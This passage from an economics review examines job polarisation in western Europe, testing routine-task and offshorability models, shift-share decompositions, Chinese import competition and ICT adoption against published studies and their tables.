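The table compares actual changes in shares of hours worked between 1993 and 2010 with the changes that the model predicts from each measure alone. It includes the eight occupations whose shares changed most and three for which the prediction from the routine measure is far off.

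| Occupation | Pay group | Actual change (points) | Predicted from routine intensity | Predicted from offshorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All high-paid** | High | +5.62 | +4.46 | +0.33 |
| **All middle-paid** | Middle | −9.27 | −6.84 | −2.59 |
| **All low-paid** | Low | +3.65 | +2.38 | +2.26 |
| Engineering and science professionals | High | +1.36 | +0.21 | −0.40 |
| Other professionals | High | +1.38 | +0.44 | −0.06 |
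| Managers of small firms | High | +0.17 | +1.32 | +0.40 |
| Metal and machinery workers | Middle | −2.08 | −1.33 | −0.39 |
| Office clerks | Middle | −2.06 | −3.63 | −0.44 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | Middle | −1.63 | −1.30 | −1.77 |
| Other craft workers | Middle | −1.66 | −1.21 | −0.78 |
| Drivers | Middle | −0.48 | +1.33 | +0.49 |
| Construction workers | Middle | −0.64 | +0.72 | +1.05 |
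| Carers, waiters and protective staff | Low | +2.36 | +2.32 | +1.15 |
| Cleaners, porters and similar | Low | +1.95 | +0.44 | +0.42 |

Routine intensity alone accounts for 79 per cent of the high-paid gain, 74 per cent of the middle-paid loss and 65 per cent of the low-paid gain. Offshorability alone accounts for 6, 28 and 62 per cent of the same changes, respectively. The two measures overlap, so their percentages cannot be added together. The low-paid gain is more than twice as large as in the 2009 study, whose data ended in 2006.

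These figures are impressive for such a simple model, but the group totals make it look more accurate than it is. It predicts too large a loss for office clerks, and gains for drivers and construction workers, who actually lost share. These errors partly cancel within the middle-paid total. The model also misses most of the growth among professionals. Across all 21 occupations, the correlation between predicted and actual changes is about 0.75 for routine intensity and 0.53 for offshorability. Goos and colleagues estimated the model's coefficients from the same employment data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the model than a successful forecast would be.

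Routine intensity usually predicts an occupation's decline better than offshorability does. The main exception is machine operators, whose decline offshorability predicts slightly better, which makes sense because companies can move assembly work abroad. For office clerks, offshorability predicts less than a quarter of the loss.

### The odd score for elementary occupations

The growth of elementary occupations seemed hard to reconcile with the routine argument, because Breemersch and colleagues gave them the highest routine score, 2.11. They say they took the index from the 2014 article and averaged it within their eight groups.

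The routine score of 2.11 for elementary occupations doesn't match that source. In the 2014 model, an occupation's predicted change within industries, leaving aside the growth or decline of the industries themselves, depends mainly on its size and its routine score. Elementary occupations held nearly 9 per cent of hours in 1993, so with a score of 2.11 they should have lost more than two percentage points within industries by 2010. The model predicts a loss of only 0.26 points for cleaners and labourers together, which implies scores close to the average. It predicts that office clerks would lose more than a quarter of their share, which implies a score of around 2.

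The 2011 version used a different index, based on O*NET. Cleaners and similar workers score 0.28 on it and labourers score 0.64, so an average of the two can't be 2.11 either. Breemersch and colleagues also couldn't have produced the figure by rescaling the 2014 index, because that would have kept clerks above elementary workers.

So the growth of elementary work is not good evidence against the task argument. For the same reason, the scores in that table are not good evidence for premise 2. Plant and machine operators score 1.85 there, but the 2014 model predicts that this group, which includes drivers, would gain share within industries. This problem does not affect Breemersch and colleagues' regressions, which sort workers by pay rather than routine score.

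The 2014 model predicts a gain of 0.44 points for cleaners and similar workers, but they gained 1.95. Labourers, the other half of the elementary group, lost about half a point, roughly as predicted. Something other than low routine intensity must have raised demand for cleaning.

The O*NET scores also show a weakness in such indices. Cleaners and similar workers have a slightly below-average rating for routine tasks, but their overall score is above average because the index divides routine content by abstract and service content, and their ratings for both are low. A job can therefore count as routine mainly because it involves little problem-solving or care for others, even if no programmer could write down the rules for doing it.

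### Where routine jobs sit in the pay scale

*Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe* (Fernández Macías and Hurley, 2017) presents the strongest challenge to premise 2. Fernández Macías and Hurley built their own measure of tasks and found that routine work was not concentrated in the middle of the skill scale. Cognitive content was linked to the expansion of higher-paid occupations, and routine content had a similar link in the opposite direction. If routine work mostly declines as skill rises, replacing it produces upgrading, and routine bias becomes hard to tell apart from skill bias. They conclude that technology was not the main cause of polarisation in the European countries that polarised between 1995 and 2007.

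Middle-paid occupations are the most routine on average, according to the O*NET scores in the 2011 version. Their simple average is about 0.7, compared with −0.1 for low-paid occupations and −0.9 for high-paid ones. But office clerks, the largest middle-paid occupation, score −0.89, which makes them less routine than waiters and carers on this measure.

The two indices that Goos and colleagues used therefore differ on which middle-paid jobs are routine. On the 2011 scores, clerical work is non-routine, while driving and construction are routine. The 2014 predictions imply the opposite. Clerks worked about 29 per cent of middle-paid hours in 1993, and drivers and construction workers worked about 28 per cent, so whichever index is right, more than a quarter of middle-paid work was not especially routine.

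The indices disagree partly because their ratings cover different things. Driving requires a lot of eye, hand and foot coordination, which lowers its score in the 2014 index, whereas repetitive physical motion counts as routine in the O*NET version. The age of the sources may also matter. Goos and colleagues used O*NET ratings from a 2006 release, and by then computers had already taken over much of clerks' typing and filing.

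Haslberger (2021), in *Routine-Biased Technological Change Does Not Always Lead to Polarisation*, accepts that technology works against routine jobs but denies that it must reduce middle-paid work. He found that technological change in ten OECD countries between 1995 and 2013 was both routine-biased and skill-biased. In his doctoral thesis, *Technological Change and Labour Market Institutions and Their Effect on Employment* (2021), he reports that routine bias went with polarisation only in countries where routine occupations were concentrated in the middle of the wage hierarchy.

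This would explain why countries with similar computers ended up with different patterns of employment. It also means the result depends on wages, which technology can change. Haslberger's analysis suggests that industrial robots lowered the relative pay of routine factory workers. If their pay falls far enough, further factory job losses count as losses of low-paid work rather than polarisation.

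Occupations rank similarly by pay across western Europe, which is evidence against Haslberger's explanation. Goos and colleagues report rank correlations between pairs of countries from 0.79, for Denmark and Portugal, to 0.98.

But Goos and colleagues' estimates of routine bias fit his distinction better than they might have expected. When they divided the 16 countries into three groups, the penalty for routine work was about 1.3 per cent a year in the Nordic countries, Ireland and the UK, but only about 0.5 per cent in a central group that includes France and Germany. Yet France and Germany were the two countries where Torrejón Pérez and colleagues found polarisation before the financial crisis, while Sweden upgraded. This is the reverse of what one would expect if stronger routine bias simply meant more polarisation, although the groups are broad and Goos and colleagues see only limited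 evidence of real differences between countries.

### American scores and changing jobs

The routine scores that Goos and colleagues used are American, so they may not describe European jobs well. They are also fixed over time, although a bank clerk in 2010 did different work from one in 1993.

Researchers have begun to replace these scores. Haslberger built measures of routine intensity and task complexity from surveys of workers in the EU between 2000 and 2015, and found meaningful differences from the established indices, between countries and over time. In *Global Divergence in the De-Routinisation of Jobs*, Lewandowski, Park and Schotte (2022) dropped the assumption that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere and estimated the routine content of occupations separately for 87 countries, which together have three-quarters of the world's workers.

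The American scores are still somewhat informative about other rich countries. Mahutga and colleagues applied the 2014 index to surveys from 38 countries and found that working hours and labour incomes declined in highly routine occupations in rich countries, but not in poorer ones. This gives some support for using the scores in western Europe, where incomes and technology are closer to American levels. It doesn't show where routine jobs fall in each country's pay scale.

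Goos and colleagues reply that using fixed scores probably leaves out little of the change over time. They cite the earlier British study by Goos and Manning, which used American ratings from different dates and found that most of the change in average task content came from people moving between occupations, not from changes in the tasks of each occupation. But that evidence predates much of the software now used to organise professional work.

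Eurofound's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work* raises the possibility that computers reduce the number of routine jobs while making the remaining work more routine. A nurse or social worker who must follow a sequence of screens and record each step in a standard form still counts as a professional or technician, with the same low routine score. If such changes are common, premise 3 is too simple, because software that helps professionals can also turn parts of their work into tasks that a later program could do.

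## Changes within industries and shifts between them

A country can lose middle-paid jobs even if no employer changes the way it works. Factories employ many middle-paid workers and restaurants employ few, so if factories close while restaurants open, the national share of middle-paid jobs falls. The task argument is mostly about changes within industries, such as a bank that does the same business with more software and fewer clerks. How much of Europe's polarisation it can explain therefore depends partly on how much took place inside industries.

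### Splitting the change in two

Economists separate the two effects with a shift-share decomposition. Let Sᵢ be industry i's share of all jobs and mᵢ the middle-paid share of the jobs in that industry. The national middle-paid share, M, is the sum of Sᵢ × mᵢ over all industries, and its change splits exactly into two parts:

ΔM = Σ (average Sᵢ × Δmᵢ) + Σ (average mᵢ × ΔSᵢ)

Each average is the mean of the values in the first and last years. The left-hand sum is within-industry change, which comes from industries altering their mix of occupations. The right-hand sum is between-industry change, which comes from some industries growing and others shrinking.

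In a hypothetical country with only two industries, manufacturing falls from 40 to 30 per cent of jobs, and the middle-paid share of manufacturing jobs falls from 70 to 60 per cent. In services, the middle-paid share falls from 30 to 28 per cent.

| | Manufacturing | Services | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all jobs (%) | 40 → 30 | 60 → 70 | 100 |
| Middle-paid share of its jobs (%) | 70 → 60 | 30 → 28 | 46.0 → 37.6 |
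| Within-industry change (points) | 0.35 × −10 = −3.5 | 0.65 × −2 = −1.3 | −4.8 |
| Between-industry change (points) | 0.65 × −10 = −6.5 | 0.29 × +10 = +2.9 | −3.6 |

The national middle-paid share falls by 8.4 points. With average employment shares as weights, 4.8 of those points (57 per cent) arise within industries. The within-industry part would be 5.2 points (62 per cent) with the starting shares and 4.4 points (52 per cent) with the final ones. So a gap of five or ten percentage points between two studies may reflect only a difference in weights.

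### Where employment polarised

Breemersch and colleagues applied this method to 14 broad industries in 19 European countries between 1997 and 2007. They decomposed the change in the combined share of low-paid and high-paid jobs. This share rises by as much as the middle-paid share falls, but it does not show which of the two groups grew. The combined share rose by 6.3 percentage points on average. They attribute 4.3 points (68 per cent) to changes within industries and 2.0 points to shifts between them.

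The two-thirds figure averages two very different patterns. Summing the contributions listed for each industry gives a gain in high-paid work of 3.60 points within industries and only 0.59 between them, while the gain in low-paid work is 0.69 points within industries and 1.41 between them. (The printed within-industry subtotals, 0.467 and 3.27, must be mistakes, because they don't match the rows above them or add up to the printed total of 4.29. The rows do add up to that total.) In eight of the 19 countries, the low-paid part of the within-industry change was negative.

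Employers across most of the economy hired more high-paid staff relative to other workers, while low-paid work grew mainly because the industries that use a lot of it expanded. The theory that computers changed the mix of staff within firms fits the growth of high-paid work much better than the growth of low-paid work.

The table gives the nine industries that matter most.

| Industry | Share of all jobs, 1997 → 2007 (%) | Low- and high-paid share of its jobs, 1997 → 2007 (%) | Within, low-paid (points) | Within, high-paid (points) | Between, relative to the average industry (points) |
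|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 26 → 22 | 32 → 37 | −0.06 | +1.19 | +0.9 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 14 → 15 | 67 → 71 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.1 |
| Public administration | 8 → 8 | 67 → 74 | −0.02 | +0.59 | 0.0 |
| Real estate and business services | 7 → 10 | 71 → 78 | +0.13 | +0.40 | +0.5 |
| Finance | 4 → 3 | 54 → 64 | 0.00 | +0.39 | 0.0 |
| Transport and communication | 8 → 7 | 33 → 37 | +0.27 | +0.04 | +0.1 |
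| Health and social work | 11 → 12 | 88 → 90 | +0.35 | −0.13 | +0.2 |
| Construction | 8 → 8 | 25 → 27 | −0.04 | +0.20 | −0.3 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 4 → 5 | 91 → 91 | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.3 |
| **All 14 industries** | 100 | 54 → 60 | +0.69 | +3.60 | +2.0 |

The last column compares each industry's proportion of low- and high-paid jobs with the national average over the period, about 57 per cent, because a shrinking industry adds to polarisation if its jobs are more often middle-paid than jobs elsewhere. Measured this way, the decline of manufacturing added about 0.9 points and the growth of business services about 0.5. Breemersch and colleagues report a between-industry contribution of −1.4 points for manufacturing, but this does not mean that its decline held polarisation back. Their formula multiplies each industry's change in size by its own proportion of low- and high-paid jobs, so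 every shrinking industry gets a minus sign. Using the national average changes the individual entries but not the total.

Manufacturing accounts for about a third of the 6.3 points of measured polarisation (1.1 points from changes within it and 0.9 from its decline), although it had only about a quarter of the jobs. In the best-known result about ICT, Breemersch and colleagues attribute a third of high-paid polarisation within manufacturing to ICT, which would be about 0.4 points of the total.

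Changes within public administration contributed more than half a point, about as much as changes within retail, and public administration faces no competition from China. Together with education, health and the other industries that Breemersch and colleagues leave out of their regressions, it produced about a quarter of the within-industry change, so their explanations for that change were not tested on this part of it.

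### What broad industries hide

Within-industry change includes shifts in employment between firms in the same industry, as well as changes inside firms. Suppose that manufacturing in the invented country consists of assembly plants, where 80 per cent of jobs are middle-paid, and development sites, where 40 per cent are. If assembly plants shrink from three-quarters to half of manufacturing jobs, the middle-paid share of manufacturing jobs falls from 70 to 60 per cent, although no plant or site has changed its mix of staff. This whole fall counts as within-industry change in the decomposition.

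Using narrower industries reduces the problem. When Breemersch and colleagues repeated their calculation for two-digit industries within manufacturing, about 92 per cent of the polarisation was still within industries. But two-digit industries are still broad. Fabricated metal products, for example, includes both metal forming and steam generators. In Denmark, about half the workers in each were in middle-paid jobs around 2000, but Chinese imports then grew much faster in metal forming. If those imports closed metal-forming plants, the closures would appear in European data as a change within one industry.

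Outsourcing creates the opposite error. When a car maker hands its canteen to a catering company, the cooks are counted under hotels and restaurants instead of manufacturing. The statistics then show low-paid jobs moving between industries, even though the same people may be cooking the same meals.

### Clerks and factory workers

Goos and colleagues found a more even split in their 2014 study of 16 western European countries. Between 1993 and 2010, the share of hours worked in middle-paid occupations fell by 9.27 percentage points. Changes within industries accounted for 4.77 points of the fall and shifts between industries for 4.50.

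Several differences in method could explain the gap between 51 and 68 per cent. The longer period includes the financial crisis, which destroyed many factory and construction jobs and so enlarged the between-industry part. Goos and colleagues also counted hours instead of people, gave large countries more weight and left out central Europe. They excluded public administration and education, where nearly all the polarisation was within the industry, but this can't explain much of the gap, because dropping those two industries, along with agriculture and mining, from Breemersch and colleagues' figures lowers the within-industry share only to about 64 per cent.

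More can be learned from individual occupations. The table also includes the changes that Goos and colleagues' model predicts from routine intensity alone.

| Occupation | Actual, within (points) | Actual, between (points) | Predicted, within (points) | Predicted, between (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All high-paid** | +3.11 | +2.51 | +3.56 | +0.90 |
| Engineering and science professionals | +1.11 | +0.25 | +0.43 | −0.22 |
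| **All middle-paid** | −4.77 | −4.50 | −3.65 | −3.19 |
| Office clerks | −2.34 | +0.28 | −3.33 | −0.30 |
| Metal and machinery workers | −0.81 | −1.26 | −0.31 | −1.02 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | −0.56 | −1.07 | −0.16 | −1.14 |
| Construction workers | +0.39 | −1.03 | +0.19 | +0.53 |
| **All low-paid** | +1.66 | +1.99 | +0.09 | +2.30 |
| Carers, waiters and protective staff | +0.65 | +1.71 | +0.32 | +2.00 |
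| Cleaners, porters and similar | +0.72 | +1.23 | −0.06 | +0.50 |

Office clerks' share of employment fell by 2.34 percentage points within industries, about half of the total within-industry loss of middle-paid work, and rose slightly as office-based industries grew. Metal workers and machine operators lost more because their industries shrank than because of changes within those industries. The decline of middle-paid work therefore includes at least two separate declines, which may have different causes.

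Technology can shrink an industry as well as change the mix of jobs within it, so the between-industry part does not necessarily reflect trade. In the earlier example of the insurer whose clerks were easy to replace, cheaper software reduced the firm's total staff by about 2 per cent, despite the extra sales. If that happens throughout an industry, its smaller share of employment appears in the decomposition as between-industry change, even though software caused it.

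Goos and colleagues built this effect into their model. It predicts 71 per cent of the between-industry loss of middle-paid work and 77 per cent of the within-industry loss, but only 0.09 points of the 1.66-point within-industry growth in low-paid work. It also predicts that shifts between industries would favour construction workers, but they lost a point, probably because the period ends in a building slump.

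Evidence from the United States suggests that shifts between industries can polarise employment without much use of computers. Bárány and Siegel (2018), in *Job Polarization and Structural Change*, date the start of polarisation in the United States to the 1950s or 1960s, when very few workplaces had a computer. They found polarisation within broad sectors too, but also found that shifts between industries affected which occupations grew.

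### Why manufacturing shrank

Breemersch and colleagues tested possible causes of the between-industry part. They related employment growth in each country's manufacturing industries from 1998 to 2007 to changes in ICT capital per hour, research spending, offshoring and net import penetration from China. Net import penetration is imports from China minus exports to China, as a percentage of the domestic use of an industry's goods. They included country fixed effects to compare industries within the same country.

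There was no detectable link between ICT and employment growth in the sample. An increase of 1 per cent in ICT capital per hour went with about 0.06 per cent less employment (a coefficient of −0.057, with a standard error of 0.076). This is only weak evidence that ICT had no effect, because the estimate is imprecise. The average industry more than doubled its ICT capital per hour, and for an increase of that size, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors ranges from a 17 per cent fall in employment to a 9 per cent rise. Job losses also raise ICT capital per hour by reducing the hours worked.

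The link with China was much clearer. Each additional percentage point of net import penetration was associated with 3.2 per cent lower employment (standard error 1.0). When Breemersch and colleagues added the years 2008 to 2010, for which they had no ICT data, the estimate fell to 2.4 per cent (standard error 0.6). Using this lower estimate, they attributed 21 per cent of the decline in European manufacturing employment between 1998 and 2010, or 944,000 jobs, to Chinese competition. They cite an estimate of about 10 per cent for the direct effect in the United States.

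The losses were concentrated in industries with many middle-paid workers. In manufacturing industries with a below-median share of low- and high-paid jobs, a one-point rise in import penetration was associated with about 6 per cent less employment. In the other manufacturing industries, imports were not associated with a decline. But those industries tended to shrink for reasons that the regression doesn't identify, which roughly offset the difference. This fits the finding that shifts among manufacturing industries contributed little to polarisation, unlike the shrinking of manufacturing as a whole.

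Breemersch and colleagues warn that these estimates may be biased. A boom in demand can raise both employment and imports in the same industry. If Spaniards build more houses, for instance, Spanish tile factories hire more workers and builders buy more Chinese tiles. The estimates then understate the harm from imports. The estimates could also overstate it, since an industry whose domestic producers are failing for other reasons will lose workers and attract imports. For this reason, the researchers kept to basic regressions, without an instrumental variable to correct the bias, and left a more rigorous analysis to others.

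Their results for services are weaker still, with only 59 observations before the crisis. They looked for indirect damage from Chinese imports, for example to a haulage company whose factory customers close. They found that employment fell by about 27 per cent for each point of import penetration among an industry's manufacturing customers, but did not fall in service industries that already had many low- and high-paid jobs. They call the estimate tentative because it is four times the American one and is statistically significant only when the crisis years are included. The same applies to their finding that the more polarised service industries grew faster.

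Even if the 21 per cent is right, Chinese competition explains only about 0.2 of the 6.3 points of polarisation through this channel, which is a fifth of the 0.9 points that came from the decline of manufacturing. Most of the decline had other causes. Breemersch and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes differences in the pace of deindustrialisation to productivity growth and to the relative prices of manufactured goods and services. When productivity rises, manufacturing employment falls unless sales grow just as fast. Some of that productivity growth may have come from computers, in which case ICT also contributed to the between-industry part in a way that their regression could easily miss.

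### Chinese imports and Danish workers

Industry data can show that manufacturing lost jobs, but not where the workers went. Keller and Utar (2016), in *International Trade and Job Polarization*, followed 900,329 people aged 18 to 50 who worked in private Danish firms in 1999, and counted the years each person spent in low-, middle- and high-paid occupations from 2000 to 2009. They measured exposure to China by each person's 1999 industry, using about 600 narrow industries, so later job changes could not affect the measure.

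Keller and Utar used instrumental variables to deal with the problem of booming demand. The main one is the growth of Chinese exports of the same products to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and the United States. If Chinese factories became better at making a product, exports to all these countries should have risen together, whatever was happening to demand in Denmark. The method fails if demand for the product changed in the same way across rich countries. The other two instruments reflect transport distances and the role of retail firms in importing.

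Exposed workers spent less time in middle-paid jobs and more time in both low-paid and high-paid ones. The coefficients are −5.4 for middle-paid work (standard error 2.3), +2.4 for high-paid work (1.1) and +2.4 for low-paid work (1.2). A worker at the 90th percentile of exposure spent just under 0.2 years less in middle-paid jobs over the decade than one at the 10th percentile. Among manufacturing workers, the difference was 0.43 years.

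Without the instruments, the coefficient for middle-paid work is −0.09, close to zero. This suggests that the bias that worried Breemersch and colleagues can be large, and that their estimates could understate the harm from Chinese imports. But the Danish estimates are imprecise. The instruments predict import growth only moderately well, and the coefficient shrank by more than half, from −12.1, once Keller and Utar controlled for the characteristics of workers, firms and products.

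Keller and Utar therefore added a second test, which needs no instrument. After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, the EU removed its quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing in two stages, in 2002 and 2005. The quotas had covered only some products, so their removal took protection away from some Danish textile firms but not from similar firms that had never had it. Keller and Utar compared 10,487 workers before and after 2002, according to how much of their employer's 1999 revenue came from goods that were about to lose protection. They used fixed effects for each worker to remove permanent differences between people, and they found no sign in the 1990s that the two groups had already been diverging.

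Middle-paid employment again fell while low-paid and high-paid employment rose. Workers at the 75th percentile of exposure spent 4.4 fewer months in middle-paid work over eight years than those at the 25th percentile. Of the machine operators in exposed firms, about 15 per cent were still machine operators by 2009, compared with 23 per cent of those in other textile firms. Almost one in ten of the exposed group had moved into personal and protective services, such as childcare or hairdressing, compared with about one in fifteen of the others.

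Education largely determined whether textile workers who began in middle-paid jobs moved up or down. Those with a college education tended to move into high-paid work, and those with no more than high school into low-paid work. Vocational training gave some protection against moving down but didn't help people move up. Overall, far more of these workers moved down than up.

Most of this polarisation happened through moves between industries. Exposure to imports reduced both middle-paid and low-paid employment in manufacturing, so manufacturing itself did not polarise in response. The growth in low-paid work came entirely from services (coefficient +4.4, standard error 1.3). The Danish evidence therefore shows a traceable path from Chinese competition to low-paid service jobs, which the European regressions do not.

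It is harder to say how large this effect was compared with that of technology. Keller and Utar added the routine index from Goos and colleagues' 2014 article to their regression. One-standard-deviation differences in import exposure and in routine intensity were associated with almost identical losses of middle-paid work. Routine intensity was also associated with more high-paid but not more low-paid employment, so they conclude that only import competition explains growth in both. However, the routine index measures the kind of work people did, not the computers their employers bought, and comparing standard deviations does not show how many jobs each force removed from the whole economy. Breemersch and colleagues cite the Danish study as attributing about a fifth of the national decline in middle-paid employment to Chinese competition.

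Denmark may also be unusual. Its firms can hire and fire easily, and the state supports people between jobs, which should make it easier for workers to change occupation. In the United States, researchers who compared regions found that Chinese competition reduced employment at nearly all pay levels rather than polarising it. Keller and Utar suggest that the difference may be due partly to policy and partly to method, because regional figures no longer count skilled people who leave a declining region, while a study that follows individuals still does.

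Their analysis of tasks gives the best reason for treating trade and computers as separate causes. Among the textile workers, those whose jobs required coordinating the whole body, which is hard to program, lost about twice as much middle-paid work as other exposed workers. Those whose jobs required repetitive motions, which are easier to program, lost nearly three times as much. People who did routine mental work, such as checking information against set standards, lost almost no middle-paid employment, even in exposed firms. Chinese competition therefore displaced Danish manual workers whether or not their work was routine, but it is a poor explanation for the decline of office clerks, who account for about half of the middle-paid work lost within western European industries.

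## Whether industries that adopted more ICT changed more

If software took over clerks' work, the industries that bought the most software should have lost the most middle-paid work. Two studies test this on whole economies. Michaels and colleagues relate the pay of three education groups to ICT in eleven countries from 1980 to 2004. *Automation and Job Polarization* (Jerbashian, 2016) relates hours worked in three groups of occupations to the falling price of computers in ten western European countries from 1993 to 2007.

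### ICT and the pay of three education groups

Nine of the eleven countries are European: Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK. The other two are Japan and the United States. Michaels and colleagues use 27 industries, leaving out mining and energy because 1980 was close to the peak of an oil boom. Some countries publish pay by education only for several industries combined, so the data cover 208 country-industry pairs.

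For each pair they calculate the wage bill share of each education group, which is the share of the industry's total pay that goes to that group. The highly educated are mostly university graduates. The middle group typically includes people who finished secondary school, attended some college or hold a non-academic professional qualification. A group's share rises if it works a larger share of the industry's hours or if its hourly pay rises relative to other workers'.

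The equation is:

ΔWᵢⱼ = cⱼ + β₁ Δ(C/Q)ᵢⱼ + β₂ Δ(K/Q)ᵢⱼ + β₃ Δln Qᵢⱼ + uᵢⱼ

W is the wage bill share of one education group in industry i of country j, and Δ is the change from 1980 to 2004. C is the yearly cost of using ICT capital, K is the yearly cost of using all other capital, and Q is value added, so C/Q is the share of value added that pays for ICT. cⱼ is a fixed effect for each country, and u is what the equation leaves unexplained. Relative wages affect how firms divide the wage bill among education groups, but Michaels and colleagues assume that labour markets are national, so cⱼ absorbs this effect.

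They estimate the equation once for each education group. The three shares add to 100 per cent, so the three values of β₁ must add to zero. If ICT polarises demand, β₁ should be positive for the highly educated and negative for the middle group.

In the table, β₁ is the percentage-point change in a group's wage bill share associated with a one-point rise in ICT's share of value added. Standard errors are in brackets. Traded industries are agriculture and manufacturing.

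| Industries and controls | High education | Middle education | Low education |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no controls | +0.72 (0.18) | −1.01 (0.30) | +0.29 (0.27) |
| All, with other capital and value added | +0.65 (0.17) | −0.78 (0.25) | +0.13 (0.26) |
| All, with country fixed effects as well | +0.47 (0.15) | −0.65 (0.20) | +0.18 (0.16) |
| Traded, no controls | +1.64 (0.45) | −1.64 (1.16) | +0.01 (1.14) |
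| Traded, with other capital and value added | +1.40 (0.43) | −0.42 (0.85) | −0.98 (1.01) |
| Traded, with country fixed effects as well | +1.29 (0.32) | −2.88 (0.84) | +1.60 (0.79) |

Across all industries, pay shifted from middle-educated workers to graduates where ICT grew faster, with no detectable change for the least educated. In the traded industries, the estimate for graduates is larger and fairly steady, but the estimates for the other two groups depend so heavily on the controls that they are hard to interpret. For example, the least educated gain from ICT in the last row but lose in the row above.

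The averages for individual industries make the pattern easier to see. All figures are changes from 1980 to 2004 in percentage points.

| Industry | ICT's share of value added | High education | Middle education | Low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | +11.2 | +19.6 | −8.2 | −11.3 |
| Post and telecommunications | +8.8 | +17.2 | +1.9 | −19.2 |
| Electrical and optical equipment | +3.8 | +14.6 | +6.2 | −20.8 |
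| Business services | +2.0 | +18.1 | −7.1 | −11.0 |
| Textiles, clothing and leather | +1.4 | +8.2 | +17.3 | −25.4 |
| Construction | +0.9 | +4.0 | +16.2 | −20.2 |
| Education | +0.4 | +11.6 | −5.4 | −6.1 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 0.0 | +7.8 | +12.5 | −20.3 |

Finance was at the high end of ICT adoption and hotels were at the low end. Graduates' share of pay rose 12 percentage points more in finance than in hotels, and ICT accounts for about 5 of those points in the estimate with all controls. The change in middle-educated workers' share was 21 points lower in finance, and ICT accounts for about 7 of those points. Business services and education also moved away from middle-educated workers while spending little more on ICT, so ICT can't explain the whole shift.

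### How sturdy the association is

The most useful check for Europe leaves out Japan, the United States and the UK. The estimates for the eight continental countries are +0.51 for graduates and −0.62 for the middle group, almost the same as for the full sample. Michaels and colleagues also ran a simpler regression for each country. The estimates were negative for the middle group in all eleven countries and positive for graduates in all but Japan.

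Other checks weaken the result somewhat. Industries that started with few educated workers may have been catching up regardless of ICT. Controlling for the education mix in 1980 hardly changes the estimate for graduates but shrinks the one for the middle group by about a third, to −0.42. When Michaels and colleagues split the period into two twelve-year halves, the estimates were typically about half as large. They attribute this to errors in the ICT data, which matter less over a long period because the real changes are bigger.

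A footnote reports that none of the estimates remained statistically significant after adding a control for each industry. The paper interprets this as a sign that the same industries changed in every country, and finds it striking that the rankings were so similar despite very different labour market institutions. That similarity counts against explanations based on national policy. But it also means that the regression mostly compares banks and telephone companies with builders and hotels across all the countries. It doesn't establish that banks changed their staff more in countries where they bought more computers. The 208 pairs are probably closer to 27 independent observations, in which case the standard errors are too small.

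Foreign trade might explain part of the shift, since industries that bought more computers may also have traded more. In the traded industries, a rise in imports and exports relative to value added was associated with a larger share of pay for graduates. But when Michaels and colleagues controlled for each industry's research spending in 1980, the trade estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.11 (standard error 0.25), while the ICT estimate fell by only about a fifth and remained significant. Their data end in 2004, before the EU began the second stage of removing textile quotas in 2005, so this is a weak test of the effect of Chinese competition. Michaels and colleagues also note that trade may push firms to innovate, and controlling for research would hide that effect.

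With all controls included, a one-point increase in ICT was associated with a 4.0 per cent rise in graduates' total pay relative to that of middle-educated workers. About three-quarters of this came from hours worked and the rest from hourly pay. There was some evidence that wages adjusted more in the United States and hours more in continental Europe, as one would expect if European wages are less flexible.

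### How much of the rise in graduate demand ICT explains

On average, ICT's share of value added doubled from 1.8 to 3.6 per cent, while graduates' share of the wage bill rose by 10.0 points. Multiplying the 1.8-point rise in ICT by the estimate of 0.47 gives about 0.86 points, so ICT accounts for 8.5 per cent of the increase in graduates' share. Without controls, the figure is 13.2 per cent. Michaels and colleagues think 8.5 per cent is probably too low, because ICT also made industries grow faster and the regression treats that growth as a separate cause.

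Using American ICT intensity in 1980 as an instrumental variable raises the estimate for graduates to +1.22 (standard error 0.53) and ICT's estimated contribution to 22 per cent with controls or 28 per cent without. Random errors in the ICT data would bias the ordinary estimates towards zero, so a larger figure is plausible if the instrument is valid. The version that Michaels and colleagues published in 2014 also has the main finding that technology accounts for up to a quarter of the growth in demand for highly educated workers.

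These larger estimates are weak evidence that ICT polarised demand. The instrumented estimate for the middle group is −0.74 with a standard error of 0.57, which is compatible with no effect. The three estimates must add up to zero, so the one for the least educated must be about −0.5. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that ICT shifted demand towards graduates and away from both other groups, which is closer to upgrading than to polarisation.

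A second instrument, the amount of routine work in each American industry at the start of the period, is closest to the task argument. It gives estimates of +1.38 for graduates and −0.43 for the middle group, but with standard errors of 1.19 and 2.36, they are too imprecise to be useful.

### Two limits of the education data

Over the period, pay shifted from the least educated workers to those with more education. The least educated workers' share of pay fell by 18.8 percentage points. The middle-educated share rose by 8.7 points overall, from 51.1 to 59.8 per cent, and fell only in the Netherlands and the United States.

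Michaels and colleagues reconcile this with their estimates by pointing to the supply of workers. If more people finish secondary school, their share of total pay can rise even while employers' demand for them falls relative to demand for graduates. The estimate of −0.65 implies that the average rise in ICT took about 1.2 points off the middle group's share, which would otherwise have risen by about 9.9 points rather than 8.7. The fall in relative demand was much smaller than the growth in supply that hid it. The timing fits this explanation, since the middle group's share rose fastest before 1986, rose more slowly after that, and fell between 1998 and 2004.

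The other limit is that education groups are not pay groups, and their definitions differ between countries. In 1980 the middle-educated received 87 per cent of all pay in Italy and 10 per cent in Spain, which must mostly reflect how the two countries classify schooling. Comparing changes within each country reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Jerbashian gives figures for where each education group works in western Europe. These are simple averages across industries, countries and years.

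| Education | In high-paid occupations (%) | In middle-paid occupations (%) | In low-paid occupations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 74 | 17 | 9 |
| Middle | 35 | 42 | 23 |
| Low | 19 | 45 | 36 |

Fewer than half of the middle-educated have middle-paid jobs, and the least educated are slightly more likely than the middle-educated to have one. A fall in demand for the middle-educated is therefore weak evidence of a fall in demand for middle-paid work, so connecting ICT to polarisation requires a study of occupations.

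### Falling computer prices and occupations

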